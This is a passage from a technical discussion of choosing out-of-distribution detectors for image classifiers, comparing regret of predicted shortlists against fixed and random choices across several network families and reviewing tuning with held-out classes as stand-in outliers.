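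For one ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, with photographs of scenes as outliers, CTM has the best (lowest) AUGRC, 175.9 in thousandths, and a detector called NNGuide has almost the same score. fDBD scores 177.8, MSP 180.2 and ViM 188.1. A shortlist of fDBD and MSP would have a regret of 1.9, the gap between fDBD and CTM, and a shortlist of MSP alone would have a regret of 4.3. The regressions' actual shortlist for this network has nine detectors, including CTM, so its regret is zero.

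The list also includes ViM, which has a regret of 12.2, and the method provides no way to choose among the nine. Picking one of them at random gives an average regret of 3.5 here, compared with 8.5 for a random pick from all 22.

Applied without refitting to ResNet-18 networks, the regressions gave these average regrets, again in thousandths:

| Outliers | Predicted shortlist | Best fixed detector | Random shortlist of the same size |
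|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.93 | 2.08 | 1.46 |
| Middle | 0.88 | 3.56 | 1.38 |
| Far | 0.50 | 2.57 | 1.43 |

Compared with always using CTM, the best fixed choice, the predicted shortlist cuts regret by 55% for near outliers, 75% for middle ones and 80% for far ones. Part of this improvement comes from the shortlist's length, since a list of about eight detectors is more likely to include a good one than CTM alone. A random list of the same length achieves 54% of the improvement for near outliers, 81% for middle ones and 55% for far ones. The rest is due to the geometry and is significant in all three groups. It comes from the detectors that use features. Among those that use the classifier's outputs, a random list did about as well as the predicted one.

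The percentages also look larger than the practical gain. If a share q of the test inputs are outliers and the rest are correctly classified known inputs, then

AUGRC = q²/2 + q(1 − q)(1 − AUROC)

so a difference in AUGRC is q(1 − q) times the difference in AUROC. With equal numbers of both, the largest improvement in the table, from 3.56 to 0.88 thousandths, amounts to about 1.1 points of AUROC. With four outliers for every known input it would be 1.7 points.

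### Other architectures

VGG-13 and ResNet-18 are both convolutional networks, and in this study both learned from the same datasets with the same three training methods. The appendices apply the same regressions to less similar classifiers:

| New classifiers | Outliers | Predicted shortlist | Best fixed detector | Random shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 ImageNet networks | Near | 1.00 | 2.80 | 1.26 |
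| 47 ImageNet networks | Far | 1.07 | 3.34 | 1.25 |
| 40 fine-tuned vision transformers | Near | 1.44 | 5.85 | 1.30 |
| 40 fine-tuned vision transformers | Far | 3.43 | 5.90 | 1.03 |
| 40 classifiers on DINOv2 or CLIP features | Near | 4.32 | 6.03 | 1.84 |
| 40 classifiers on DINOv2 or CLIP features | Far | 8.08 | 0.85 | 1.28 |

On ImageNet, the best detector was on the predicted shortlist in 57% of cases, compared with 37% expected by chance. This made little difference to the average regret, because usually two other detectors were almost as good as the best one. On the vision transformers, random lists did better than the predicted ones.

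The regressions' recommendations are limited to detection scores that worked on VGG-13. Scores that measure how badly a compressed version of the features reproduces the original were often best on the transformers but rarely on VGG-13, so they were seldom among the recommendations. Refitting the regressions on transformers trained on three of the datasets and testing on the fourth did not solve the problem. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier therefore limit their claim to closely related convolutional networks.

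Sixteen of the 47 ImageNet networks are ResNet-50s that differ mainly in how they were trained. For these, the predicted shortlist had a regret of 0.30 on near outliers, compared with 1.03 for a random one. The researchers call this breakdown exploratory, and the advantage was smaller and not significant for far outliers. Krumpl and colleagues found that the best detector depends on the training recipe even when the architecture stays the same, and the geometry seems to capture part of that dependence here.

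### Using known classes as stand-ins for outliers

Developers often have to choose a detector's settings, and most published methods tune them on a collection of outliers. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* that the choice of collection can shift a detector's FPR95 enough to change which detector ranks first.

They instead make outliers from the training data. They remove a few classes at random, train a new network on the remaining ones, and treat the removed classes as unknown. After repeating this with different removals, they choose the settings that work best on average and apply them to the original network, which was trained on all the classes. Removing too few classes gives a poor sample of possible outliers, and removing too many makes the new networks unlike the original, so they also choose how many to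 remove by testing on freshly drawn samples.

Mondal and colleagues compared their method with tuning on pictures of random noise and on known pictures with small, deliberately misleading alterations. Their method was consistently better for detectors with many settings and about equal for those with few. It requires training several extra networks, which takes a lot of computation at the scale of ImageNet.

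The same experiment could in principle provide the missing forecast, because the AUROC on the removed classes measures detection directly. Mondal and colleagues use it only for tuning. As a forecast, it would have two weaknesses. First, the removed classes come from the same collection as the known ones, so the AUROC would mostly reflect detection of near outliers in a familiar style. Second, it is measured on retrained networks, and Szyc and colleagues' k-nearest-neighbours results differed by up to 50 points between seeds. For a detector that unstable, the forecast would describe the average result of the training recipe and could be far off for the one network in use.
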